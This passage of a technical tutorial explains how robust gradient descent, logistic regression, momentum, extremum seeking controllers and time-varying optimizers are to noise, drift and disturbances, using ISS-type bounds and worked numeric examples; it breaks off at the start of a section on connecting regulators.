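Cui and colleagues conclude that the flow is NSS if α is of class K∞, and both small-covariance NSS and integral NSS if α is only of class K. If α is only positive away from zero, the flow is integral NSS.

These conditions are sufficient, but a different V can give a stronger result. For the cost ln(1 + z²), they establish only integral NSS. With V = z², LV = −4z²/(1 + z²) + σ², so the flow tolerates any steady noise with σ² below 4. Any nonzero constant error in the gradient, though, still makes the flow diverge from some starting points.

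*Logistic regression* is a more practical case. It fits the probability that an item belongs to one of two classes, and its cost is the average of −ln(probability assigned to the correct class). Cui and colleagues assume that no linear rule separates the two classes, even with ties allowed, so the cost rises in every direction from its minimum. Along any ray from the minimum, the slope increases to a positive limit, and taking the smallest slope over all directions gives a K-PL function. This function can't be of class K∞, because each item contributes only a bounded amount to the gradient.

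Suppose a model is trained on items that all look alike, three quarters with label 1 and the rest with label 0. The model has one parameter θ and predicts p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The slope of the cost is p − 3/4, and the minimum is at θ = ln 3, about 1.10. If a fault shifts the slope by −0.2, θ settles at 2.94. If the shift is −0.25, θ grows forever. An attacker can produce a shift of −0.25 by changing every label 0 to 1, which makes the data separable. The ceiling on the error here, 0.25, is therefore the fraction of labels that must change to make the data separable.

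Under white noise, Cui and colleagues prove small-covariance NSS for logistic regression. The squared distance from the minimizer can be used to prove that the flow is NSS at every noise level. Far from the minimizer, the gradient reduces this squared distance at an expected rate that grows at least in proportion to the distance, while the noise adds to it at a fixed rate. Even so, in the example with σ = 1, θ has a long-run standard deviation of 2.4 and an average of 2.0, well above the minimizer at 1.10. The noise averages to zero, but the cost is less steep to the right of the minimizer, so θ spends more time there.

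*Momentum* gives the iterate a velocity v, as if a ball with friction c were rolling on the graph of J:

dz = v dt, dv = −η∇J dt − cv dt + Σ dB.

For costs with bounded curvature, the guarantees are the same as without momentum. The proof adds a multiple of v·∇J to the energy, for the same reason that the damped spring proof adds a similar cross term. When friction is strong, the motion approaches ordinary gradient flow with learning rate η/c.

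On z²/2, if white noise enters through the gradient, the long-run variance of z with momentum is the same as in the ordinary flow with learning rate η/c. But momentum can amplify worst-case errors more. With η = 1, the equation is that of the damped spring, so the worst-case gain is 1.39 for c = 1 and 12.7 for c = 0.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary flow. Light friction therefore doesn't increase the variance in this comparison, but it leaves the algorithm vulnerable to errors that vary in step with its oscillation.

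If the curvature is unbounded, as it is for the regulator near the edge of its stabilizing set, Cui and colleagues let the learning rate depend on the cost. For the regulator without momentum, they prove NSS if the learning rate grows faster than the cube of the excess cost. This would be a strange rule for an actual algorithm, because it raises the learning rate where the curvature is high, and the theorem for finite steps requires smaller steps there. The rule works for the flow because the flow runs in continuous time and its noise does not grow with the learning rate. If the noise comes from the gradient estimate, a higher rate amplifies it too.

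### What the theorems assume about the cost

The steps must be short enough for the curvature, so the user needs to know L. For the regulator, the available formula for L depends on A, B, Q and R, and b₁ depends on the optimal controller. But people estimate the gradient from data mainly because they don't know A and B. In that case the theorem still guarantees that a ceiling exists, but doesn't give its value.

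Requiring a unique minimizer is a stronger restriction. It excludes costs with several separate minima or a connected set of equally good solutions. Such connected sets are common in models with more parameters than they need. If the set is closed, Sontag's size functions can measure the distance to it, but the gradient theorems are stated for a point. The K-PL condition also excludes saddle points and inferior local minima. None of the three papers covers deep networks, whose costs generally have all of these features. Cui and colleagues list constrained problems, nonsmooth problems, and reinforcement learning beyond the regulator as future work.

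Even Flint's square-root program falls outside the theorem. Its cost (x² − 2)² has minima at √2 and −√2 and a peak between them at 0, where the gradient is zero. Restricting x to positive values leaves one minimizer, but the cost at the edge, x = 0, is only 4, so nothing keeps the guess from crossing. We can still work out by hand how large an error the program can withstand. Between 0 and √2, the slope that pushes the guess back up is at most 4.35, at x = 0.82. If a steady gradient error is smaller than that, a guess that starts near √2 stays near it. A larger error can push the guess down past zero, and when the error stops, the program converges to −√2.

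## Optimizers that can only measure the cost

A solar panel delivers the most power at one voltage, which changes with the light and the temperature. The panel's controller can measure the power at the present voltage, but not the slope of the power curve there. To find the slope, it can raise and lower the voltage slightly and check whether the power rises and falls with it.

*Extremum seeking* continuously adjusts a controller's action to reduce a cost that it can only measure. The controller adds a small oscillation, the *dither*, to its action, multiplies the measured cost by the same oscillation, and uses the result to move in the direction that lowers the cost. In *Extremum Seeking Control*, Nešić lists uses in anti-lock brakes, engine valve timing and bioreactors. According to *Extremum seeking from 1922 to 2010*, industrial use grew much faster than the theory, and the first rigorous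 stability proof for the classic scheme came only in 2000.

### The loop and its average

For a cost J with a single variable, the simplest loop is

dx/dt = −(2k/a)·sin(ωt)·J(x + a·sin(ωt)).

The action is x + a·sin(ωt), where x is the centre of the action, and a and ω are the amplitude and frequency of the dither. The gain k sets how fast x moves. The loop uses only the measured value of J at the current action.

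To see where x goes, write s for sin(ωt) and expand J around the centre:

J(x + as) = J + as·J′ + (a²s²/2)·J″ + (a³s³/6)·J‴ + …

Now multiply by s and average over one cycle. Odd powers of s average to zero, s² averages to 1/2 and s⁴ to 3/8, so the average is aJ′/2 + a³J‴/16, plus smaller terms. Multiplying by −2k/a gives

dx/dt ≈ −k·(J′ + (a²/8)·J‴).

This step, called *averaging*, is valid if ω is much larger than k, so that x barely moves within a cycle. On average, the loop performs gradient descent with a slightly wrong gradient, and its own dither causes the error.

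The idea is easiest to see with a square wave, which switches the action between x + a and x − a. With k/a in place of 2k/a, the average is exactly −k·(J(x + a) − J(x − a))/(2a), which is −k times the usual finite-difference estimate of the slope. The estimate's error term is (a²/6)·J‴, a third larger than for the sine.

### The offset and the oscillation

The centre settles where J′ + (a²/8)·J‴ = 0. If the cost is symmetric around its minimum, this is the minimum itself. Otherwise it is usually some distance away. Take J = x²/2 + x³/6, which has a minimum at 0 and is steeper on the right. The condition becomes

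x + x²/2 + a²/8 = 0,

so the centre settles at about −0.02 for a = 0.4 and −0.005 for a = 0.2. Halving the amplitude quarters the offset.

The action also keeps swinging by a distance a on either side of the centre. For a = 0.4, this raises the average cost by about 0.04, while holding the action still at −0.02 would give a cost only 0.0002 above the minimum. While the dither continues, the offset slightly lowers the average cost, which is lowest with the centre at −0.04 because the cost rises less steeply to the left of the minimum.

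A large dither can also carry the loop past a local optimum. Tan, Nešić and Mareels (2006), in *On non-local stability properties of extremum seeking control*, give the example of a loop maximizing −x⁴ + (80/3)x³ + 2x² − 80x + 1, which has a local maximum at −1, a minimum at 1 and its global maximum at 20. With a dither amplitude of 0.1, a loop that starts to the left of the local maximum gets stuck there. With an amplitude of 2.1, the averaged slope stays positive until the centre is 0.11 short of the global maximum, where it settles. An amplitude of 2.0 would be just too small to carry the loop past the local maximum.

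### Why the guarantee is only semi-global

However high the frequency, averaging can fail if the loop starts far enough away. On J = x²/2, the equation for large |x| is approximately dx/dt = −(k/a)·sin(ωt)·x², with the solution

1/x(t) = 1/x(0) + (k/(aω))·(1 − cos(ωt)).

If x(0) is negative and |x(0)| is greater than aω/(2k), the right side reaches zero within half a cycle, so x goes to infinity. For k = 1, a = 0.2 and ω = 100, this happens when x(0) = −11. Doubling ω prevents it for x(0) = −11, but x still goes to infinity from x(0) = −21. *Initialization-Free Lie-Bracket Extremum Seeking in ℝⁿ* (2024) describes the general problem. Far from the optimum, the difference between the loop and its average can grow faster than the average itself, so a global result needs extra conditions that limit this growth.

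Most theorems therefore promise semi-global practical stability. Tan and colleagues prove it for the case in which the controller reads the cost through a *plant*, a physical system with its own dynamics. They maximize an output y with the update

dx/dt = K·δ·ω·a·sin(ωt)·y,

where K is fixed and the designer tunes a, δ and ω. Let z combine the errors in the centre and in the plant's state. The theorem says that there is a function β of class KL with the following property. For every starting radius R and every tolerance ν, there are upper limits on a and δ, and for every choice of a and δ below those limits there is an ω small enough that

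|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, a²δω·t) + ν whenever |z(0)| ≤ R.

You choose R and ν first, then a and δ, and finally ω, whose value may depend on all the others. So a designer who fixes the parameters first can't use the theorem to find out which starting points are safe.

The time inside β is multiplied by a²δω, so settings that allow more distant starts or a smaller lasting error generally also make the loop slower. The theorem doesn't give numbers for the limits. *Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable* (2025) notes that such proofs show only that suitable parameter intervals exist, under a worst-case analysis. If you know upper bounds on the cost, its slope and its curvature, you can calculate a sufficient frequency and a bound on the lasting error. *A Robust Time-Delay Approach to Extremum Seeking via ISS Analysis of the Averaged System* (2023) belongs to a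 line of work that does this by treating the gap between the loop and its average as a disturbance.

### Reading the cost through a plant

When the action changes, a plant takes time to settle, so the measured cost lags behind. Krstić and Wang announced the first stability proof for general nonlinear plants in *Design and stability analysis of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear systems* (1997). The journal version is *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems* (2000). Their result is local, so it holds for starting points close enough to the optimum but doesn't specify how close. Tan and colleagues extended it to any bounded set of starting points under stronger assumptions: the plant must have one globally stable equilibrium for every constant action, and the steady-state output must have a single maximum, with the slope pointing towards it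 from everywhere.

Both proofs rely on three separate time scales. The plant must settle quickly compared with one cycle of the dither, and the centre must move slowly compared with that cycle. The dither frequency ω must therefore be high when the cost is static, but a plant also sets an upper limit on it. If the plant settles in about a second and we leave a factor of ten between scales, ω is about 0.1 radians per second and k is about 0.01, so the centre takes more than a minute to halve its error.

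If the dither frequency is too high, the loop can move in the wrong direction. Suppose the measured cost passes through two lags of one second each, with transfer function G(s) = 1/(s + 1)². The lags weaken and delay the dither's effect on the measurement, and they multiply the loop's average speed by the real part of G(iω). At ω = 0.1 this factor is 0.97, so the lags hardly matter. At ω = 1 the response is a quarter of a cycle late and the factor is zero. At ω = 2 the factor is −0.12, and the centre slowly moves uphill.

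In a nonlinear plant, the lag can vary with the operating point. The loop can then settle far from the optimum, at a point where the response lags the dither by a quarter of a cycle. In *Multiple Stationary Solutions to the Extremum Seeking Control Problem*, Trollberg and Jacobsen analyse such solutions for any dither frequency, without assuming that the loop is near the optimum. A loop in this state looks as if it has converged to the optimum, but restarting it from a different point or lowering the dither frequency can show that it has not.

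Tan and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the plant dx/dt = −x + u² + 4u and the output y = −(x + 4)², where u is the action and x is now the plant's state. With K = 4, a = 0.3, δ = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, the loop converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum at u = −2. Doubling a to 0.6 makes convergence much faster but the neighbourhood larger. Raising δ to 1.4 or more makes the loop unstable.

The example doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires negative curvature at the maximum, but the example's steady-state output, y = −(u + 2)⁴, has zero curvature there. The loop works anyway because the dither reaches the steeper parts of the curve on both sides. Near the optimum, the loop's recovery rate is proportional to a⁴, so doubling the dither amplitude a makes recovery sixteen times faster. The factor a²δω in the theorem would suggest only four times faster.

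### Tuning with a noisy measurement

The simple loop multiplies both the measured cost and any measurement error by 2k/a. On J = x²/2, an error of D·sin(ωt), in step with the dither, has exactly the same effect as an added slope of D/a, and it moves the centre by D/a. The worst case is a square wave of amplitude D in step with the dither, which moves the centre by about 1.27D/a. Neither shift depends on k.

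We can use this to choose the dither amplitude a. The dither itself adds a²/4 to the average cost, and a sinusoidal error in step with it adds (D/a)²/2. Their sum is smallest, about 0.71D, when a is about 1.19·√D. For D = 0.01, the best amplitude is about 0.12, and the average excess cost is about 0.007.

If the measurement error is white noise of intensity σ, the centre's long-run standard deviation is σ√k/a. Quartering the gain k halves this deviation but makes recovery four times slower. A lower gain therefore helps against random noise, as a smaller step size does in gradient descent, but not against errors synchronized with the dither.

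Many versions of the loop also contain filters. A *high-pass filter* subtracts a running average from the measured cost to remove its constant part. That part gives no information about the slope, but it moves the centre back and forth with an amplitude of 2k/(aω) times the constant. For a constant of 10 with k = 1, a = 0.2 and ω = 100, this amplitude is 1, five times that of the dither. A *low-pass filter* smooths the slope estimate after the multiplication. Tan and colleagues show that neither filter is necessary for convergence.

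The low-pass filter may help less than expected. On x²/2, it smooths the centre's motion, but white noise leaves the centre with the same long-run variance whatever the filter's cut-off frequency. When k and the cut-off are both 1, the filter adds enough delay to turn the averaged loop into the earlier damped spring, which raises the worst-case gain for errors in the slope estimate from 1 to 1.39.

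| Setting | Signs that it is too low | Signs that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude a | Measurement noise moves the centre | The action swings widely, and an asymmetric cost shifts the centre |
| Frequency ω | The centre ripples, and distant starts escape | A slow plant lags, and the loop slows, stalls or goes uphill |
| Gain k | Recovery is slow | The centre ripples or diverges, and random noise affects it more |
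| High-pass cut-off | Changes in the cost's level make the centre ripple | The loop slows, since the filter also removes part of the dither's effect |
| Low-pass cut-off | The centre overshoots and oscillates | The slope estimate is rough |

Nešić also treats the shape of the dither as a design choice. His loop converges at a speed proportional to the dither's average power, so it converges twice as fast with a square wave as with a sine wave of the same amplitude.

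### ISS bounds for the loop

An error in step with the dither can do the most harm, and earlier robustness proofs usually ruled it out. Some assumed that the disturbance was uncorrelated with the dither, and others assumed that it changed smoothly. Suttner and Dashkovskiy's *Robustness properties of a large-amplitude, high-frequency extremum seeking control scheme* (2020) allows any bounded disturbance in the measurement or the action. If the controller can set the speed of the action directly, their scheme reduces to the simple loop with a high-pass filter.

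They show that if the averaged system is ISS, the real loop inherits a similar bound. For a fixed amplitude a there are functions β of class KL and γ of class K such that, for every starting radius, every tolerance ν and every ceiling on the disturbance, all sufficiently high frequencies give

|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, t) + γ(‖w‖∞) + ν.

Here z combines the errors in the centre and in the filter. The disturbance w includes the measurement error, multiplied by the loop's factor of 2k/a, and any push on the action. The bound differs from ordinary ISS because the frequency needed depends on the starting radius and the largest disturbance allowed, and because ν remains even without a disturbance. The action still swings by a around the centre.

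Suttner and Dashkovskiy obtain this for a specific cost function by assuming that it has a single optimum with nonzero curvature, bounded curvature everywhere, and a slope that grows without bound with distance from the optimum. They also require the function to be exactly symmetric in some neighbourhood of the optimum, because otherwise the averaged system would settle at the offset point.

If the slope doesn't grow without bound, a weaker theorem guarantees only that the loop tolerates disturbances up to some small size, which may depend on the starting radius. The theorem covers ln(1 + x²), for example, the earlier cost function for which any constant gradient error makes descent diverge if it starts far enough from the minimum.

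Suttner and Dashkovskiy also explain why the dither shouldn't shrink as its frequency increases. An earlier family of schemes sets the dither amplitude to a = 1/√ω, which removes the oscillation in the limit but multiplies measurement errors by √ω. At ω = 10,000, the action swings by only 0.01, but when the cost is x²/2, a measurement error of 0.01 in step with the dither moves the centre of that swing by 1.

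In the usual schemes, convergence takes longer for more distant starts and smaller tolerances, without limit, as Poveda and Krstić (2019) note in *Fixed-Time Extremum Seeking*. Their remedy is to replace the slope estimate g with

|g|^(1−α)·sign(g) + |g|^(1+α)·sign(g), with α between 0 and 1.

The first term is stronger than g near the optimum, and the second is stronger than g far away. For the function x²/2, the averaged system then reaches the optimum within π/(2kα) time units from any starting point. With k = 1 and α = 1/2, this limit is about 3.1 time units, while ordinary gradient flow takes 9.2 to get from x = 100 to x = 0.01.

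The real loop still reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. In *Nonsmooth Extremum Seeking Control With User-Prescribed Fixed-Time Convergence* (Poveda and Krstić, 2021), the designer has to choose the speed of the low-pass filter first, then the dither's amplitude, then its frequency, and finally the timescale separation from the plant. The limits on each choice depend on the earlier ones.

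*Fixed-Time Input-to-State Stability for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Composite Lyapunov Functions* (2024) extends fixed-time convergence to an ISS property for systems with two time scales, and applies it to optimizing a plant whose inputs vary slowly. How much the change helps depends on where the disturbance enters. For x²/2 with k = 1 and α = 1/2, a constant disturbance of 0.1 on the centre leaves an averaged error of about 0.01 instead of 0.1, and a disturbance of 10 leaves 4 instead of 10. But if the slope estimate is wrong by a constant 0.1, the centre still settles 0.1 away, because the loop stops wherever the estimate is zero. For the same reason, the change doesn't remove the offset that the dither causes.

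With the original loop, a constant push of size b moves the centre a distance b/k from the optimum of x²/2, as it does with the marble. *Extremum seeking with drift* gives a tuning procedure that keeps practical convergence despite such a push.

### Designs in which the dither fades

If the dither causes both the offset and the oscillation, letting it fade should reduce them. Nešić describes a loop that starts with a large amplitude, to pass local optima, and then lowers it slowly. This loop doesn't divide by the amplitude a, so it slows down as a falls. Suppose that a decays exponentially, and that a small number ε sets how slowly it decays relative to the centre's motion. On a cost of x²/2, at least a fraction exp(−a/(2ε)) of any error that appears when the amplitude is a will then remain. With ε = 0.05 and an initial amplitude of 2, the initial error practically disappears. But if something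 pushes the centre away after the amplitude has fallen to 0.01, 90 per cent of the displacement remains forever.

Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstić (2024), in *Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence*, instead keep dividing by the fading amplitude, so the loop doesn't lose speed. In the notation of the simple loop, the amplitude is a(t) = a₀·exp(−λt). The centre and the action both converge exactly to the optimum. A second design reaches it at a time the user sets in advance. *Asymptotic, Exponential, and Prescribed-Time Unbiasing in Seeking of Time-Varying Extrema* (2024) describes the exponential design as the first with exact convergence at a rate the user chooses. It also reports that other researchers have disputed, in theory and in simulations, an earlier claim of exponential convergence for a design that adjusts the amplitude using the measured output.

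For exact convergence, the centre's error must shrink at least as fast as the dither amplitude a. Otherwise the centre eventually ends up outside the region of safe starting points, whose radius on x²/2 is about aω/(2k) and therefore shrinks with a. The dither's decay rate λ must then be smaller than k times the curvature at the optimum, so the user needs a lower bound on an unknown curvature. The high-pass filter must also estimate the minimum cost quickly, because any error in the estimate is divided by a, and its cut-off must be above 2λ.

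The loop also needs increasingly accurate measurements. For example, let J = x²/2 with k = 1, λ = 0.5 and a₀ = 0.2, and let the measured cost have an error D of one millionth, in step with the dither. This error displaces the centre by about (2/3)·D/a(t), which grows as the dither fades. After 11 time units the displacement is larger than the dither, and it keeps doubling every 1.4 time units until averaging breaks down. Random measurement noise has a similar effect. A persistent measurement error, however small, therefore prevents exact convergence.

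If the optimum drifts at a constant speed, the centre follows at a distance that doesn't shrink, so the condition that the error shrink along with the dither eventually fails. The 2024 paper on time-varying extrema uses separate designs for moving optima.

Yilmaz and colleagues also analyse a version in which the amplitude falls to a positive floor instead of zero. The loop starts with a large dither and ends up as an ordinary constant-amplitude loop, with a small offset and oscillation and limited sensitivity to noise. For x²/2 and measurement errors of up to D, the earlier calculation suggests a floor of about √D.

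## When the target itself moves

A solar panel's controller must keep searching for the best voltage, because that voltage changes whenever a cloud passes. We can bound the controller's error by treating this moving target as fixed and its movement as a disturbance.

Let x*(t) be the minimizer of the cost J(x, t) at time t, and v(t) its velocity. Gradient flow with gain g follows dx/dt = −g∇J(x, t), so the error e = x − x*(t) obeys

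de/dt = −g∇J(x, t) − v(t).

The target is now e = 0, which stays put, and the velocity enters as an ordinary disturbance. Suppose that J always has curvature of at least m in every direction. Then the slope away from the minimizer is at least m|e|, and

d|e|/dt ≤ −gm|e| + |v|.

This is the marble's inequality with a = gm. If the target's speed never exceeds v_max,

|e(t)| ≤ exp(−gmt)·|e(0)| + v_max/(gm).

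With a top speed of 1 and gm = 4, the lasting lag is at most 0.25. A target that moves at constant speed on a quadratic cost with curvature m produces exactly this lag, and x is then where the target was 1/(gm) time units ago. If the target slows to a stop, the lag goes to zero.

Simonetto, Dall'Anese and colleagues (2020), in *Time-Varying Convex Optimization*, survey algorithms that work in steps. Suppose each update multiplies the distance to the current minimizer by at most ρ < 1, and the minimizer moves by at most K between updates. Then

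|e_{k+1}| ≤ ρ(|e_k| + K),

so the lasting error is at most ρK/(1 − ρ) just after an update and K/(1 − ρ) just before one. With 20 updates per time unit, a target speed of 1 gives K = 0.05. For ρ = 0.8, the two bounds are 0.20 and 0.25, close to the flow's lag. Five gradient steps per update would cut them to 0.024 and 0.074, for five times the computation. But if the length of the minimizer's path keeps growing in proportion to time, no fixed number of such steps brings the error to zero. *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) derives the same kind of recursion for a model trained on a stream of data.

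### Comparing two trajectories

A user may not know how fast the minimizer moves, but may know how fast the data change. Davydov, Centorrino and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Varying Convex Optimization*, therefore study systems dx/dt = F(x, θ(t)), where θ is a changing parameter such as the amount of sunlight. They assume that F changes by at most ℓ per unit of θ, and that the system is *contracting* with some rate c > 0. This means that any two solutions x and y with the same θ(t) approach each other:

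|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ exp(−ct)·|x(0) − y(0)|.

The equilibrium then moves by at most ℓ/c per unit of θ, and the lasting error is at most ℓ/c² times the maximum speed of θ. Gradient flow on a cost with curvature of at least m is contracting with rate gm. For J = mx²/2 − θx, ℓ is g, and the bound equals the actual lag when θ changes at a constant rate.

The proof never singles out a fixed target. Davydov and colleagues add an input to the system and observe that the moving equilibrium is itself a solution, with its own velocity as the input. The actual state is another solution, with input zero. The lag is the distance between them, which they bound by *incremental ISS*:

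|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t) + γ(‖d₁ − d₂‖∞).

Here x and y are any two solutions, d₁ and d₂ are their inputs, β is of class KL and γ is of class K. If y stays at an equilibrium at zero with d₂ = 0, the bound becomes ordinary ISS. *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) characterizes incremental stability using Lyapunov functions of two states, which decrease as the states approach each other.

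Incremental ISS is a stronger property than ISS. The system

dx/dt = −x³ + 3x² − 2.5x + d

is ISS, because its pull always points to zero and grows without limit. But when d stays at 0.5, every start below 1 leads to 0.29 and every start above 1 leads to 1.71. Two solutions that start at 0.99 and 1.01 therefore end up 1.41 apart, although they have the same input. Contraction rules this out.

### Balancing drift against noise

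A higher gain shortens the lag but also multiplies any error in the gradient. A low gain slows recovery even when the target is fixed, and when the target moves, it also leaves the system far behind.

Suppose the target moves at constant speed v on a quadratic cost with curvature m, and the gradient carries white noise of intensity σ. The average position lags by v/(gm), and the noise scatters the state around it with variance gσ²/(2m). The mean squared error is

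v²/(g²m²) + gσ²/(2m),

which is smallest when g³ = 4v²/(mσ²). For v = m = 1 and σ = 0.25, the best gain is 4:

| Gain | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the target moves eight times as fast, the best gain quadruples and the typical error doubles. When the noise pushes the state directly, as it did with the marble, there is no such trade-off, because a higher gain reduces both parts of the error.

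Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a similar result for stochastic gradient descent. They assume unbiased gradient estimates with variance at most σ² and a curvature between m and L. If the minimizer's mean squared movement per step is at most Δ², the lasting mean squared error is, up to a constant factor, at most

ησ²/m + (Δ/(mη))²,

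where η is the step size. The best η for this bound is (2Δ²/(mσ²))^(1/3), or 1/(2L) if that is smaller. When the drift is small compared with the noise, they recommend starting with a large step size and repeatedly moving it halfway towards the best one. This schedule approaches the error floor sooner than using the best step size throughout.

*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) shows that, in a one-dimensional model with Gaussian noise and moderate drift, a well-chosen constant step size achieves the smallest possible worst-case error up to a constant factor, even compared with estimators that use future observations. The proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 8,192, so the result gives little indication of the size of the error in a particular case. The paper also allows persistent noise, and a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors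 raises the bound on the squared error about sevenfold.

His bound measures drift by the sum of the squared movements, so a sudden move raises it more than a gradual one over the same distance. Suppose a noiseless tracker removes a tenth of its error at each step. The squared errors add up to about 526 if the target moves by 10 in one jump, and to about 10 if it covers the same distance in 1,000 equal steps. The drift part of the bound is also 10 for the even movement, but it is 10,000 for the jump, about 19 times the actual total.

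Choosing the step size this way requires knowing both the drift and the noise. Khodadadian's alternative is to run several trackers with different step sizes and combine them. This requires extra observations of the target to judge which trackers follow it well.

Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) argue in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* that momentum makes tracking worse when drift dominates, because old gradients point to where the target used to be. Their bounds contain a drift penalty that goes to infinity as the momentum parameter approaches 1, and in their experiments tracking got worse with stronger momentum and faster drift. But their lower bound applies to the worst sequence of objective functions, and some targets cause no such penalty.

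If the damped spring from earlier is pulled towards a moving point x*, it follows x″ + 0.1x′ + x = x*. When x* moves at constant speed 1, the spring lags by 0.1, the same as plain gradient flow with gain 10. But when x* oscillates at the spring's natural frequency, the spring's error is ten times the amplitude of x*, while the plain flow's error is a tenth of that amplitude.

### Predicting the target's motion

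The lag disappears if the controller adds the target's velocity to its own motion. Since ∇J is always zero at x*(t), differentiating this condition in time gives

v = −H⁻¹·∂ₜ∇J,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J and ∂ₜ∇J is the rate at which the gradient at a fixed point changes. The *prediction-correction* flow evaluates this formula at the current x and adds a correction towards the minimizer:

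dx/dt = −H⁻¹·(κ∇J + ∂ₜ∇J), with κ > 0.

Along this flow the gradient changes at the rate H·dx/dt + ∂ₜ∇J = −κ∇J, so it decays like exp(−κt) however fast the target moves. The distance to the minimizer is at most |∇J|/m, so it decays too. Davydov and colleagues prove the same result for contracting systems in general, provided the user knows the parameter's rate of change.

Any error in predicting the target's motion acts as a disturbance. In the earlier example, with gm = 4 and a target speed of 1, gradient flow alone has a lag of 0.25. Adding a velocity estimate that is off by 10 per cent reduces the lag to 0.025. But if the target reverses and the controller keeps adding the old velocity, the error is 2 and the lag grows towards 0.5, twice what it would be without prediction.

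In discrete time, the error without prediction is proportional to the time h between updates. Simonetto and colleagues explain that prediction can make it proportional to h² if J is smooth enough, the algorithm starts close enough, and it solves the prediction problem accurately. Suppose the target's speed and acceleration are at most 1 and h = 0.1. The target moves by up to 0.1 between updates, but continuing its last movement in a straight line predicts its next position to within about 0.01. In a robot-tracking example from the survey, prediction reduced the error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time.

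Straight-line prediction also amplifies noise. It doubles the latest position and subtracts the one before, so independent errors in the two positions produce a prediction error 2.2 times as large. *A Regression-Based Prediction-Correction Method for Stochastic Time-Varying Optimization Problems* (2025) instead fits the prediction to a series of past estimates, and bounds the expected error that persists when the objective function is known only from samples.

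By the earlier internal model principle, an algorithm can track a moving target exactly only if it has a part that can generate the target's motion, and gradient flow contains only an integrator. In *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization*, Bianchin and Van Scoy (2024) prove a version for smooth convex costs with bounded variation. Under some technical conditions, a gradient-based algorithm that starts close enough tracks the minimizer exactly if and only if it contains a model of how the problem varies. Their design needs the rule by which the parameter changes but, unlike the prediction-correction flow, doesn't need the parameter's current value.

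For a target with constant speed, a second integrator is enough:

dx/dt = −g∇J + z, dz/dt = −k∇J.

The flow settles with ∇J = 0 and z = v, so it matches the target's velocity without anyone measuring that velocity. In the example from the table, with g = k = 4, this removes the lag of 0.25 and raises the variance from noise by a quarter, but the typical error still falls from 0.43 to 0.40. If the target accelerates at a constant rate b, a lag of b/(km) remains.

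Costs that aren't quadratic need larger models. Van Scoy and Bianchin (2026), in *Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization*, point out that if the parameter oscillates at π/3 radians per step, such a cost can also produce motion at frequencies 0, 2π/3 and π. Their method includes a model of each frequency and requires the user to know the original one. For optimizers that steer a physical plant, *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments* (2025) finds that many existing methods track exactly only when the outside signals are constant.

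### Targets that move too fast, jump or split

The lag formula assumes that the pull keeps growing with distance. If the pull levels off, the system can only follow targets below a certain speed. With the earlier pull x/√(1 + x²), it falls further and further behind a target that keeps moving at speed 1 or more. No choice of gain helps if the motor's top speed is lower than the target's, or if each update takes longer to compute than the time available.

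If the curvature is at least m only within a distance R of the minimizer, the formula is valid only for speeds below gmR. Above that speed the state may leave the region and never return, even if the target stops. Researchers who study abrupt changes in the climate call this *rate-induced tipping*. *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) uses the example

dx/dt = (x + y)² − 1,

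where y slowly rises. For any fixed y, the state x = −1 − y is stable, but states above 1 − y go to infinity. If y rises at a constant rate r, the variable u = x + y follows du/dt = u² − 1 + r. It settles at −√(1 − r) when r is below 1, and goes to infinity when r is above 1. The equilibrium was locally stable for every fixed y, so checking the stability of each frozen system would not have revealed the danger.

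A brief burst of speed can be harmless. In the paper, y rises smoothly from 0 to 3 along a tanh curve and then levels off. The critical top speed for this curve is 3, three times the limit for a rise that never ends.

A jump has no finite velocity, so the bound based on top speed does not apply. Each jump acts like one of the earlier knocks to the marble. With gm = 4 and jumps of size 1 at least one time unit apart, the error is at most 1.02 just after a jump and 0.02 just before the next.

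The distance to the minimizer is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the cost is linear on an interval of width D and its slope slowly changes from negative to positive. When the slope changes sign, the minimizer jumps from one end of the interval to the other. An algorithm that exactly minimizes the latest known cost at every step is then off by D for one step, however short the steps are. But the cost is almost flat at that moment, so the excess cost is at most D times the step length and goes to zero as the steps get shorter.

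A local minimum can also disappear. In an example from Bianchin and Van Scoy, the cost is

(x² − 1)² + 8x/(3√3) + θx.

As θ rises to zero, a local minimum on the right merges with a local maximum at x = 0.58 and vanishes. A system that was following this minimum must then move to the remaining one near x = −1.15, no matter how slowly θ changes.

A minimum can also split in two as a parameter p changes. The function x⁴/4 − px²/2 has one minimizer, at 0, when p is negative, and two, at √p and −√p, when p is positive. The curvature at 0 falls to zero as p reaches zero, so the lag formula fails there. Once p is positive, there is no longer a single target, and a tiny disturbance can determine which minimum the system follows. Treating both minima as the target set makes the distance to the target meaningful again, but that distance doesn't show which minimum the system is near.

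Movement can even help when there are several local minima. *Escaping spurious local minimum trajectories in online time-varying nonconvex optimization* (2019) studies when a solution that starts out following a poor local minimum switches to following a better one.

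## Connecting several regulators

The disturbance acting on one regulator often comes from another regulator with its own target. A fridge warms the kitchen, and a warmer kitchen makes the fridge work harder. Each system may be input-to-state stable (ISS) when we treat the other's state as its disturbance. Whether the two together stay near their targets depends on how they are connected.

### Chains

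In a chain, each system disturbs the next and nothing comes back. A chain of ISS systems is always ISS. Take two marbles, the first of which pushes the second:

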